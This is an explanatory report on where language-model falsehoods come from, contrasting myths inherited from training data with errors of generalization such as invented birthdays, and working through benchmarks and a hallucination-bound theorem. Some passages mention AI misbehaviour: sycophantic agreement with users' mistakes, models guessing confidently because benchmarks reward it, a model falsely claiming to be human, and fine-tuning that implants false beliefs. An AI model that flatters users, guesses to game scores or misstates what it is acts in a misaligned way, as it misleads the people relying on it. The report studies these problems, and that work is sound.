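# Falsehoods Inherited from Training Data and Falsehoods Made by Generalization in Language Models

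## How a language model comes to say something false

A language model is a computer program that generates text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Developers train these models on very large collections of text, mostly from the web, and the models learn many facts from it. They also give false answers. Some of these repeat falsehoods in the training text, while others contain new falsehoods that the model forms from material that may be entirely true. Readers usually cannot tell which has happened from the answer alone.

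Language models sometimes agree with the common misconception that autistic people have no empathy. *When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026) compares people with recent language models on 28 items about autism. On average, the models endorsed the myths more often than the people did. The empathy myth, which 15.2% of the people accepted, was among those where people most clearly did better. The models did better on more technical myths and on myths that scientists have widely debunked in print, such as the claim that screen use causes autism. We would expect this pattern if the models' answers follow what people have written, though a questionnaire alone cannot prove it. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) had already built a test around popular misconceptions.

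*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports three attempts to get the birthday of its first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, from DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model. The prompt told the model to reply only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in the autumn. The web is unlikely to hold three wrong birthdays for one computer scientist. Much more likely, the model had no usable record of the date and generated a plausible one each time. When asked for the title of Kalai's dissertation, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Meta's Llama gave three different titles with three different years, all of them wrong.

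To a user who asks once, the myth and the birthday look the same: a short, specific statement with no sign of doubt. The empathy answer, if the model took it from its data, is an *inherited falsehood*, a false output that the model gives because false statements in its training data taught it. The birthday is an *error of generalization*, a false output that the model forms from data that do not contain the falsehood. (Learning theorists use "generalization error" for something else, namely how badly a model does on average on data it has not seen.)

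Even the best current models recall facts imperfectly. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual knowledge across economically relevant fields, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy of any model, at 79%. The other 21% includes questions the model declined to answer as well as those it answered falsely.

### From a corpus to a set of probabilities

A model's *corpus* is the text its developers train it on. Most companies keep theirs private, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI released with all of its training data. The main part of that corpus contains about 5.9 trillion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. This is not especially large. The first generation of Apertus, another fully open family, was trained on 15 trillion tokens in over 1,000 languages, according to *Apertus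 1.5* (2026).

Nobody can fact-check a collection of that size by hand, but developers do clean it. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), describes the usual steps. Software removes duplicates and boilerplate, and a classifier scores each document for quality, often by its resemblance to Wikipedia or to books. The score doesn't measure truth, so a well-written page with a false claim on it can pass.

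*Pretraining* is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The model receives a stretch of text from the corpus and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. Jurafsky and Martin use the phrase "So long and thanks for". A model might give 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". The corpus shows which token really came next, and the *loss* measures how badly the model predicted it: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual token. If "all" comes next, the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If "that" comes next, it is −ln 0.08, or about 2.53. Over a text of T predictions the training program takes the average:

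L = −(1/T) · Σₜ log p(next token at position t | all the tokens before it)

The model consists of adjustable numbers called parameters, often billions of them. The *gradient* is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, and each slope is the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. The training program moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, takes the next batch of text, and repeats.

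The training loss does not depend on whether the text is true. Suppose a sentence opening occurs 100 times in the corpus, and 70 writers complete it with a misconception and 30 with the correct fact. If the model gives probability q to the misconception and the rest to the fact, its average loss is −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.7. A perfectly fitted model would then repeat the misconception seven times in ten. In real text, the surrounding words shift the odds, but the same principle applies. Jurafsky and Martin write that these training algorithms have no way to enforce that the text a model generates is true.

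The same procedure explains the wrong birthday. The corpus may never give the date, or may give it only once, which isn't enough for the model to retain it. The model has still learned from many sentences about other people that a date follows "was born on". Nothing favours one date over another, so spreading the probability evenly over the year gives the lowest loss. To generate text, the software draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text so far, and runs the model again on the longer text. It therefore produces a date, which is right about once in 365 tries. This can happen even if no document in the corpus contains an error, and Kalai and colleagues prove a theorem to that effect.

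### Base model and post-training

Pretraining produces a *base model*, which does little besides continue text, but this is enough to answer some questions. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a good base model given the words "Q: Who wrote the book 'The Origin of Species'? A:" should assign a high probability to "Charles" and then to "Darwin".

*Post-training* turns the base model into an assistant. Developers first train it on instructions with suitable responses, using the same loss as before. Then they take pairs of responses in which people have marked one as better, and adjust the model to favour that one. Ettinger and colleagues add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the training program rewards good ones, such as correct solutions to mathematical problems. Post-training takes much less data than pretraining. For Olmo 3, *Operationalising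 the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts post-training at 45 billion tokens and pretraining at 5.93 trillion, more than 130 times as much. Most of a model's training text, true and false, therefore comes from the pretraining corpus.

Post-training can still change which falsehoods reach the user, but it affects the two kinds differently. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that it reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Guessing is harder to reduce, which they attribute to the tests developers use to compare models. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing a birthday can raise a model's score but cannot lower it.

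### Memorizing and generalizing

A model can output a sentence because it has stored that sentence or because it has learned a pattern from which the sentence follows. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with arithmetic. A model that correctly gives 2¹⁰⁰ as 1267650600228229401496703205376 may have memorized that line from its training data or may have calculated the number, and we can't tell which from the output alone.

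Morris and colleagues base their definition on compression, since a model that predicts a text well can also be used to encode it in few bits. They take a reference model that represents general knowledge of the language, usually a larger model with much more training data, and count the bits needed to encode a text with it. Then they count again using both the reference model and the trained model. The reduction in bits measures the information the trained model holds about that particular text beyond general patterns, which they call *unintended memorization*. *Generalization* is the information a model holds about the process that produced the data.

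Researchers measured how much a model can store by training small models on random strings of bits, which contain no patterns to learn, so anything the models retained had to be memorized. The models could store about 3.6 bits per parameter. On real text, models memorized until they approached this capacity. With more data, they retained less about individual samples and relied more on reusable patterns.

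Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold 28.8 billion bits, or about one bit for every 520 tokens. Such a model cannot be a copy of its corpus, so it has to generalize. Their own experiments stop at 1.5 billion parameters, so this is an extrapolation, but the gap is so wide that the conclusion hardly depends on the exact figure. Users also want the model to generalize, because one that could only recite would be useless for any new question.

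A model can inherit a falsehood through generalization as well as memorization. If a myth occurs on thousands of pages, each time in different words, the model learns it as a pattern across those pages and may state it in a sentence that nobody ever wrote. The falsehood is still inherited, because the data contained the claim, though not in those words.

### What people mean by "hallucination"

The everyday name for all such errors is "hallucination", but researchers disagree about what it covers. The term came into use in computer vision, as *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) recounts. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces how its meaning then changed. Researchers in machine translation used it for translations unrelated to the source sentence. In work on summaries, it came to mean anything that the source document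 did not support, even if it was true. Once models began to answer questions from memory, many writers extended it to any fluent but factually wrong statement.

Many people now use "hallucination" for both the myth and the birthday. *HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) defines a hallucination as any stated fact that conflicts with established knowledge or with the text the user supplied, then sorts these errors by their relation to the training data. In a Type A error, the data contained the correct fact but the model got it wrong. In Type B, the data contained the false claim, or the model took a claim out of context. In Type C, the data contained neither the correct fact nor the false one. The empathy myth would be Type B. The birthday is Type C, unless Kalai's real birthday is in DeepSeek's training data, in which case it is Type A.

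*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination differently. It does not count a false answer as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it. For example, a model with data up to September 2023 might name Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. That answer became false after the Paris games of 2024, but it agrees with what the model learned. This rule also excludes myths learned from the web, but it still counts the invented birthday as a hallucination. Two teams using different definitions could therefore test the same model on the same questions and report different hallucination rates without either making a mistake.

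The field shows no sign of agreeing on what "hallucination" means. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, examined 91 papers from five leading conferences and found that only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. They propose rephrasing the question several ways and checking whether any version produces the right answer. If none does, and the model never expresses doubt, they call the error a confabulation. This is a useful test of whether the model can reach the fact, but it doesn't identify the error's origin, because a firmly learned myth and a birthday the model never learned could both fail every rephrasing. "Inherited falsehood" and "error of generalization" are clumsier terms than "hallucination", but they distinguish the two origins.

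### Errors that come from the prompt or from a retrieved page

Sometimes the falsehood comes from the text the model is processing when it answers. Bang and colleagues imagine a user who supplies a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars and then asks where, according to the document, they took place. A model that answers "Mars" repeats a falsehood the user supplied. An assistant can also copy an error from a web page it has just retrieved, or go along with a user's mistaken remark, a tendency known as sycophancy.

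A model can also make a false statement when the text it was given is accurate. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model summarizes an article reporting that a company earned $2.1 billion and missed the forecast of $2.3 billion, but writes that the company beat expectations. Many researchers call an error that contradicts the supplied text *intrinsic*.

These errors need separate treatment, and here we consider only the origin of what a model produces from its training. Separating the two takes some care. An assistant with web search switched on may repeat a myth from a page it has just read, and the training corpus would then be the wrong place to look for the source. In Kalai and colleagues' test with the dissertation, none of the models searched the web.

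### Why the origin matters

Suppose a developer wants to get rid of both the empathy myth and the invented birthday. Removing the documents that repeat the myth before the next training run, or adding enough pages that correct it, can make the false answer less likely. But a search of the corpus would find no page that gives Kalai's birthday as 15 June, and filtering would not teach the model the real date. A developer who mistakes this error for an inherited one can pay for a filter and a new training run and still get wrong birthdays. Adding a document with the right date might help, as might post-training that rewards the model for admitting that it does not know.

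This report first defines inherited falsehoods exactly, because a corpus can "contain" a claim in more than one sense. It then covers errors that arise from true data, including why some remain even in a well-fitted base model and how a model joins parts of true statements into a false one. Experiments on false data come next, since a model does not take up every false statement it reads. The report then explains how to trace a particular wrong answer by searching the corpus for the claim or estimating how much each document contributed, and discusses how far to trust such estimates. Most people have no access to the corpus, so it also describes other tests. It then considers text written by models, because one model's error of generalization can become a false statement in the next model's data. Remedies come last, just before the conclusions, because the choice of remedy depends on all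 of these topics.

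## What it means for a falsehood to be inherited from the data

When Lin and colleagues asked GPT-3, a large language model that OpenAI released in 2020, how long a goldfish's memory is, it answered three seconds. That is a popular myth, and the obvious explanation is that GPT-3 got it from its training data. This could mean that the corpus contains the claim, that the claim is a likely answer in the kind of text the model learned from, or that the model gives the answer because of the documents that state it and would give it less often if its training data had left them out. A false answer can come from the data in one of these senses but not another, and only the last sense is about what caused the answer.

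### Whether the corpus contains the claim

Anyone with access to a corpus can search it for a claim. In HALoGEN, Ravichander and colleagues use such searches to sort model errors into three types. In Type A, the corpus contains the correct fact. In Type B, it contains a false or out-of-context version. In Type C, it contains neither, and they attribute the error to over-generalization.

An error can belong to both Type A and Type B, because one type depends on whether the training data contains the correct fact and the other on whether it contains the false one. The paper's example is Barack Obama's birthplace. A corpus may include news articles that correctly give it as Hawaii and conspiracy sites that give it as Kenya. If a model answers "Kenya", the error belongs to both types.

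The wording about context in Type B matters a good deal for code. Models that write programs sometimes import packages that do not exist in Python's public package index. Ravichander and colleagues found many of these names in pretraining corpora. When they read some of the matching documents, they found names of files inside the programmer's own project, packages that had gone out of use, functions from other packages, and names from other programming languages. These names were correct where the programmers wrote them but became wrong when a model used them elsewhere.

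The standard for "contains" also varied with the task. For an invented meeting between two historical figures, Ravichander and colleagues counted an error as Type B if a single document contained both names, whether or not it mentioned a meeting. For a US senator's education, they required the senator's name and the wrong college to appear together, and then checked a sample of ten documents for the false claim itself. A Type B label is therefore weaker evidence of an inherited falsehood in the meeting task than in the senator task.

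Classifying an error as one of the three types doesn't establish its cause. The invented package names include "my_class" and "your_module". Programmers often write such placeholders, so a corpus is likely to contain them, but a model that has learned how programmers name things could also produce them without having read those exact words. In a Type A error, the presence of the correct fact in the training data doesn't explain why the model failed to give it. A Type C error may still come from false data if the claim follows from several documents that never state it. Ravichander and colleagues leave causal questions and implicit facts to future work.

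A myth can even appear on a page written to refute it. A search for the goldfish claim would find articles that debunk it, and removing those articles would probably make the false answer more common.

### Whether the claim is a likely answer

In 2021, Lin and colleagues used a different test, calling a false answer an *imitative falsehood* if it has a high likelihood on the model's training distribution, the general pattern of text that the corpus was drawn from. If people who write about goldfish often give the memory span as three seconds, a model that imitates them well will too.

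They contrasted this with arithmetic. GPT-3 answered the question "What is 1241 × 123?" with 14812, but the correct answer is 152,643. People rarely write 14812 as the answer to that multiplication, so a model that imitated its training text more closely would give it less often. Closer imitation would not remove the goldfish myth and might make it more frequent. Since larger models generally predict text better, Lin and colleagues expected them to make fewer errors like the arithmetic one and more errors that imitate their training text.

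The definition sets no threshold for "high", and it doesn't require anyone to have written a falsehood. For example, GPT-3 answered "Are you a human?" with "Yes, I am". This is false when a machine says it, but it is a likely answer because the people who write it are telling the truth.

TruthfulQA consists of 817 questions that some people would answer falsely. Among four sizes of GPT-3, the share of truthful answers fell from 37% for the smallest to 20% for the largest, which had 500 times as many parameters. An instruction to be truthful raised the largest model's score to 58%, the best result of any model in the main study. A person with internet access scored 94%.

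Part of this fall could have come from how Lin and colleagues chose the questions. They selected 437 of them by testing candidates on the largest GPT-3 and dropping those it consistently answered correctly, which would lower its score whatever the cause of its errors. But they wrote the other 380 without testing them on the model, and the average truth score on these also fell, from 0.38 for the smallest GPT-3 to 0.28 for the largest. Truthfulness also fell with size in GPT-Neo/J, another model family, which they had not used to filter questions.

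They also wrote control questions by changing one to three words of the originals. GPT-3 wrongly answered that fortune cookies originated in China, but correctly answered that chocolate chip cookies originated in the United States. Larger models did better than smaller ones on the controls. Rewording the original questions barely changed the scores. This is good evidence that odd phrasing did not cause most of the errors, though Lin and colleagues acknowledge that weaknesses related to meaning are harder to rule out.

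Truthfulness fell with model size because larger models gave more myths and fewer uninformative answers. TruthfulQA counts uninformative answers, such as "No comment" and true but irrelevant replies, as truthful. But the share of GPT-3's answers that were both true and informative rose slightly, from 14% for the smallest model to 18% for the largest.

### What became of the scaling trend

For a while, further evidence supported the imitation explanation. Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Emergent Inabilities?*, tested eight models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, at several points during training on the same corpus. On the multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA, larger models were less accurate, and accuracy fell during training, faster in the larger models. We would expect this if longer training makes a model imitate text that contains myths more closely.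 *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which larger models do worse, lists TruthfulQA under "unwanted imitation".

The trend did not last in newer models. In an appendix, Lin and colleagues report several whose scores rose again at the largest sizes, including InstructGPT, which OpenAI had fine-tuned on human preferences, and Gopher, whose developers had filtered its pretraining data more heavily. Scores also rose for an Anthropic model trained to behave as though it always had a prompt encouraging honesty, but without that training the model still got worse with size. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested larger models on eleven other tasks where performance had fallen with size. Performance fell and then recovered on six of them, and kept falling on four. More recent base models tend to improve on TruthfulQA as they grow, even before post-training.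 The falling scores were therefore specific to certain models around 2021, and checking whether larger models repeat a falsehood more is no longer a way to identify it as inherited.

Bang and colleagues point out that some of TruthfulQA's reference answers are wrong or out of date. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, show that a simple classifier with six surface features can often separate the test's correct answers from its incorrect ones, and they have released a cleaned version of the test. According to *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026), there is evidence that the test has leaked into training data. A model trained on the questions and their correct answers can score well without becoming any less likely to repeat other myths.

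### Whether removing the documents would change the answer

The causal test compares two models. Let D be the corpus, q a question and F a false answer to it. Let S be the set of documents in D that state F, and write D∖S for the corpus without them. The contribution of S to the false answer is then

p_D(F|q) − p_{D∖S}(F|q)

where p_D(F|q) is the probability that a model trained on D answers q with F, and p_{D∖S}(F|q) is the same probability for a model trained without S. Training involves chance, for example in the order of the documents, so each probability should be an average over several training runs.

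Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives the goldfish myth with probability 0.60, and a model trained without the pages that state it does so with probability 0.05. The pages contribute 0.55, so the answer is almost entirely inherited. Suppose the first model also answers "China" to the fortune cookie question with probability 0.60, but this falls only to 0.50 when the pages that make the claim are left out of training. Those pages contribute only 0.10, and most of the time the model would have given the same answer without them, perhaps because so much text mentions fortune cookies together with Chinese restaurants. The other tests would not show this difference, because a search of the corpus would find both claims and both answers are likely.

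This formula adapts an idea from *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021), which defines the memorization of a document as the difference between how accurately models predict its text when they have trained on it and when they have not. To measure this, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models for each of three datasets, giving each model a random quarter of about two million documents. Each document was therefore in the training data of roughly 100 models and missing from that of the other 300, so the same 400 models could score every document. The formula here applies this comparison to the answer to a question instead of a document's text, and it removes at once all the documents that state the claim.

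*Counterfactual retraining* means training a model again without certain documents to see whether an output changes. This was practical for Zhang and colleagues because their models had only about 112 million parameters. For large models, researchers usually have to use gradients to estimate the effect instead.

### False documents that change nothing

The fortune cookie numbers were invented, but models do sometimes favour a falsehood before they are trained on any document that states it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta on synthetic documents asserting false claims. Some of these claims were that surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, had not happened. The events took place after the model's original training data ended. Even before fine-tuning, the model tended to favour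 the false version when it answered at all.

A corpus could hold thousands of documents with such a claim, and a search would find them all, but they would contribute little because the model already assigned the claim a fairly high probability.

### Many copies of the same claim

The opposite problem arises when a claim is so common that no single document matters. Suppose the idealized model from the previous section, which repeats a myth as often as its sources do, is trained on 700 pages that state the myth and 300 that state the correct fact. The table shows what happens as developers remove false pages.

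| False pages removed | False pages left | True pages left | Probability of the myth | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 700 | 300 | 0.7000 | – |
| 1 | 699 | 300 | 0.6997 | 0.0003 |
| 350 | 350 | 300 | 0.5385 | 0.1615 |
| 700 | 0 | 300 | 0 | 0.7000 |

Removing one page has almost no effect, and adding up the individual effects does not give the full effect, since 700 times 0.0003 is only 0.21. If there were no true pages, removing any one false page would leave the probability at exactly 1. Each page would then have an effect of zero, although together the pages would be responsible for the whole answer.

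Real text behaves in a similar way. Zhang and colleagues found two nearly identical news items about stock options, one for Digital Realty and one for Abercrombie & Fitch. Both had memorization scores of about 0.036, whereas an unusual report in capital letters scored 0.65. A model that had not seen one of the stock items had probably seen others like it. To test how much of a widely repeated falsehood a model inherited, we therefore have to remove all the documents that state it, including paraphrases. If the search misses half of them, the test will underestimate how much was inherited.

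### Fiction, satire and outdated facts

A document can contain a false sentence even though its writer made no mistake. When Lin and colleagues asked GPT-3 what the function of a monkey's paw is, it answered that the paw is a talisman that grants wishes. This is true in a well-known horror story, but false by the standard of TruthfulQA, which counts only literal truth about the real world. If developers removed the story and everything written about it, the answer would presumably disappear, so those documents contribute heavily to it. But the story was not meant as a claim about real paws. The model reproduced its content without the context that made it fiction. Satire can cause the same error, and may be harder for a model to recognize because a satirical page often looks like a news report.

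Outdated pages, like those that still name Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics host, were correct when written. Whether a model inherits a *falsehood* from such a page depends on whether we judge the page by the date it was written or the date of the question. The formula gives the same number either way because it measures only how much the documents contribute. We have to decide separately whether they count as false.

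It is reasonable to count fiction, satire and outdated pages as sources of inherited falsehoods if the model repeats what they state and would do so less without them. This does not make them bad data, since deleting every novel, for example, would also remove a lot of accurate information about novels.

### True statements that mislead

Sometimes every document is true but the selection is not representative. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the results of individual coin flips. No document stated how often a coin landed heads, but models trained on a coin that landed heads 80% of the time gave a higher probability to the answer 0.8 than models trained on a 70% coin did. The researchers could use these probabilities to correctly classify 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models, although the models were not very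 accurate in absolute terms.

Suppose someone flips a fair coin 1,000 times and gets 500 heads and 500 tails, then publishes all the heads but only 125 of the tails. Each published record is true, but 80% of them are heads. A model trained on these records could conclude that the coin is biased. No document states this, so S is empty and the contribution is zero. The conclusion is an error of generalization, though a careful statistician with the same records would make it too. The 375 missing tails cause the error, but a test that only removes documents cannot detect the effect of documents missing from the data.

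### New falsehoods from false premises

Treutlein and colleagues also showed that a model can work out a fact that no single document contains. They invented the name "City 50337" for Paris and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on its distances and directions to known cities, all at least 2,000 kilometres away. They did the same for four other cities, with about 5,000 examples each. No example identified the city or the country. They then asked the model to name each city without showing it the distances again. It gave the correct name 56% of the time on average. It also did better than chance at picking out the local food.

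Treutlein and colleagues had to allow for lucky guesses when testing whether the models had learned this. In a similar experiment with mathematical functions, a model might answer "x + 14" some of the time regardless of what it had trained on. They checked how often the model gave the same answer when asked about a different function. Subtracting this baseline serves much the same purpose as p_{D∖S}(F|q) in the formula.

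Now suppose somebody had replaced the distances from Paris with distances from Lagos. A model that reasoned just as well would conclude that City 50337 is Lagos. No document states that, so S is again empty and the formula gives zero. Widening S to include documents that directly imply the claim would not help, because no single distance implies it. The falsehood fits the description of an error of generalization, because the model forms it from data that do not contain it, but it also fits the description of an inherited falsehood, because the model learned it from false statements.

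A model trained on the correct distances could also answer "Lagos" by making a poor inference. In the experiment, the models failed to name the right city 44% of the time, although their data were accurate apart from some deliberate noise. A model can therefore produce the same false sentence by reasoning well from false data or by reasoning badly from true data.

Slocum and colleagues observed something close to the first of these with ordinary facts. One of their false claims was that bakers typically bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Models trained on synthetic documents asserting such claims often applied them in tasks that did not mention them, including writing code for a smart oven and estimating what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. A wrong estimate of a maintenance budget may depend on the false temperature even if the estimate appears nowhere in the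 training data. But the synthetic documents also described some consequences of each claim, so not every such answer was a new inference.

These experiments fine-tuned models on narrow sets of documents designed for the purpose. Treutlein and colleagues found the ability unreliable, especially for complex patterns, and their models are now old. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, but they could not tell whether size was the reason. It is still unclear how often ordinary pretraining produces falsehoods in this way.

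### Inheritance as a matter of degree

The goldfish and fortune cookie examples differ in degree. One simple measure is the share of the false answer's probability that disappears when the documents are gone:

[p_D(F|q) − p_{D∖S}(F|q)] / p_D(F|q)

With the invented numbers, this is 0.55/0.60, or about 92%, for the goldfish myth, and 0.10/0.60, or about 17%, for the fortune cookies. No natural cutoff between these values separates errors of generalization from inherited falsehoods.

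The result also depends on which documents we imagine removing. In the Lagos example, removing the documents that state the conclusion changes nothing, because there are none. Removing the false distances would change the answer a great deal. Removing every document that mentions City 50337 would make the answer disappear even if all the distances had been correct. A model with no training data would produce no falsehoods, so every error would seem to come from the data. The test is evidence of inheritance only if it removes false statements and leaves the true ones in place. Even then, two researchers can disagree about the same answer if one removes only the pages that state it and the other also removes the false premises behind it.

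## Why training on true statements alone still leads to false ones

If a model's training corpus contained no false statements, all of the model's false answers would be errors of generalization. Kalai and colleagues prove that even then, a base model will generate falsehoods if it predicts its source text well and some of the facts in that text follow no pattern.

A model that always answers "I don't know" never states a falsehood, and neither does one that only recites documents from an error-free corpus. But both are bad at predicting new text, which is what pretraining trains models to do. The proof therefore has to connect a model's error rate to how well its probabilities fit the source.

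### From generating statements to judging them

Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible but false ones, and let |V| and |E| be the number of statements in each. The training text comes from a probability distribution p that assigns zero probability to every statement in E. The model's own distribution is p̂, and its error rate, err, is p̂(E), the total probability it assigns to false statements.

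A model that generates statements can also classify them. Imagine a test in which a coin flip decides between a true statement drawn from p and a false one picked at random from E. We look up the probability that the model gives to the statement, and call the statement valid if this is above 1/|E| and invalid otherwise. The share of wrong verdicts is the misclassification rate, err_iiv (for "is it valid"). Kalai and colleagues prove that

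err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

δ measures the model's *miscalibration*. Let A be the set of statements to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. Then δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|, the gap between how often the model generates statements in A and how often they occur in the source.

The classifier wrongly accepts a false statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Each false statement appears in the test with probability 1/(2|E|), so the model generates the accepted ones more than twice as often as they appear there. The classifier wrongly rejects a true statement if the model gives it a probability of 1/|E| or less. Suppose such statements make up a fifth of the source text. If δ is zero, the model must also generate low-probability statements a fifth of the time. The true ones are few and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so they make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's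 output, and the rest of that fifth must be false.

In an invented example, the source gives the birthdays of 100 people, all equally often, and the corpus covers 80 of them. The model learns those 80 dates perfectly. It assigns a fifth of its probability to the other 20 people, spread evenly over their possible dates. There are 100 × 364 = 36,400 false statements, so the threshold is 1/36,400, or about 0.00002747. Each statement about one of the 20 people gets 0.01/365, or about 0.00002740. This is just below the threshold, so the classifier rejects the 20 true statements about them. These make up a tenth of the test, so err_iiv is 0.1. With |V|/|E| at about 0.003 and δ at zero, the model's error rate must be at least 0.197. The actual rate is 0.2 × 364/365, or about 0.199.

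A model that only recited the 80 known dates would make no errors. All of its statements would be above the threshold, compared with 80% of those in the source, so δ would be 0.2. The bound would then be slightly below zero, which any error rate satisfies.

### Why δ is small after pretraining

A weather forecaster is *calibrated* if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. Requiring δ to be zero is a much weaker condition because it involves only one threshold. Even a model that gave every statement the same probability would meet it.

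Kalai and colleagues show that ordinary training pushes δ towards zero. Suppose we multiply the probability of every statement in A by a factor s, then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The average loss over the source text changes by

−p(A) · log s + log(1 + (s − 1) · p̂(A))

At s = 1, the slope of this expression is p̂(A) − p(A), which has absolute value δ. If δ is not zero, a slightly different s would lower the loss. Training should make such a simple improvement if the model is flexible enough.

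This loss is an average over everything the source could produce, including text that is not in the corpus. A model that only recited the corpus would get the lowest loss on the corpus itself. The argument therefore applies better to pretraining, where most of the text in each batch is new to the model, than to many passes over a small dataset.

OpenAI's calibration charts for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. The charts support the assumption only indirectly, because choosing among four options is not the same as generating statements freely.

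### Arbitrary facts and singletons

The general bound is useful only if we know how hard the classification is. We know this for birthdays, because nothing else about a person reveals the date. Kalai and colleagues call such facts *arbitrary*. In their model, each question c has one correct answer, chosen at random from a set of possible answers and independently of all other questions. E_c is the set of wrong answers to c, which has 364 members for a birthday. The training data contain N examples, each a question with either its correct answer or "I don't know".

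A *singleton* is a question that the training data answer exactly once, and the singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N. With a probability of at least 99%, any training algorithm produces a model for which

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The 2 appears because each question has two valid responses, the right answer and "I don't know". The term with N allows for chance in which examples the corpus happens to include.

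The singleton rate estimates how often the next example from the same source would contain a fact that the corpus lacks. This works because, if we remove one example from the corpus at random, the remaining examples lack its fact only if that fact was a singleton. Alan Turing devised this estimate, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

No classifier can beat chance on a person whose birthday is missing from the corpus. Suppose a classifier accepts k of the 365 dates. On average, it rejects the true date with probability 1 − k/365 and accepts a share k/365 of the false ones. True and false statements are equally common in the test, so it is wrong half the time for any k. Doubling this error rate on the missing facts gives an overall error rate about equal to their share of all facts.

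This example uses sr = 0.20 and δ = 0. The second term is 2/364, or about 0.005, and the rest depends on the size of the corpus. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm with a known upper bound on its error rate. The last column shows that bound.

| Training examples N | Allowance for chance | Lower bound on err | Ceiling for the best-case algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁵ | 0.329 | none (below zero) | 0.241 |
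| 10⁶ | 0.118 | 0.077 | 0.212 |
| 10⁸ | 0.015 | 0.180 | 0.201 |
| 10¹⁰ | 0.002 | 0.193 | 0.200 |

With fewer than about 330,000 examples, the theorem guarantees nothing at this singleton rate. With a very large number of examples, the lower and upper bounds on the error rate are both close to 20%. These rates weight each person by number of mentions, so someone whose birthday comes up a thousand times counts a thousand times as much as someone whose birthday comes up once. Users who mostly ask about obscure people would therefore see more errors.

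The algorithm in the last column memorizes every answer in its data, including those that appear only once, and errs only on questions that its data never answer. The theorem therefore does not imply that models get singletons wrong. A real model may well forget a birthday it has read once, but the theorem does not cover failures of memory.

Kalai and Vempala (2024) earlier proved a similar bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, for models that generate text without a prompt and cannot answer "I don't know". They called facts that appear only once in the training data *monofacts*. One of their examples is a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard should be able to predict such sentences, but almost any that a model makes up will be false. If half of such sentences appear only once in the training data, a calibrated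 model should be wrong in about half of those it generates.

Kalai and Vempala exclude *systematic* facts, such as 572 < 120523, because a model can learn the rule behind them. They see no statistical reason for models to invent academic references, since even an uncited paper tends to appear on its author's website and in several indexes, so few titles are monofacts. The theorem is therefore a poor explanation for the invented titles of Kalai's dissertation. They suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause of false references.

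### Errors where a pattern exists

A model can also get facts wrong even when they follow a rule. If no setting of its parameters can represent the rule, every version of the model will misclassify many statements, and the general bound implies that it will also generate errors. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with trigram models, an old type that predicts each word from the two before it. Consider the openings "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". Both end in "out of", so a trigram model makes the same predictions for each, although "her mind" should follow the first and "his mind" the second. If the two openings are equally common, the model is wrong at least half the time, however much data it is trained on.

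Modern models have subtler limits. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 each time. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, not as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly found one D. Kalai and colleagues infer that V3 was a poor model for the task, assuming that the two models had similar training data.

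Some problems are too hard for any model. A securely encrypted message has a correct decryption, but no efficient algorithm can find it without the key. If a user asks a model for the decryption and it answers anyway, the answer will nearly always be wrong.

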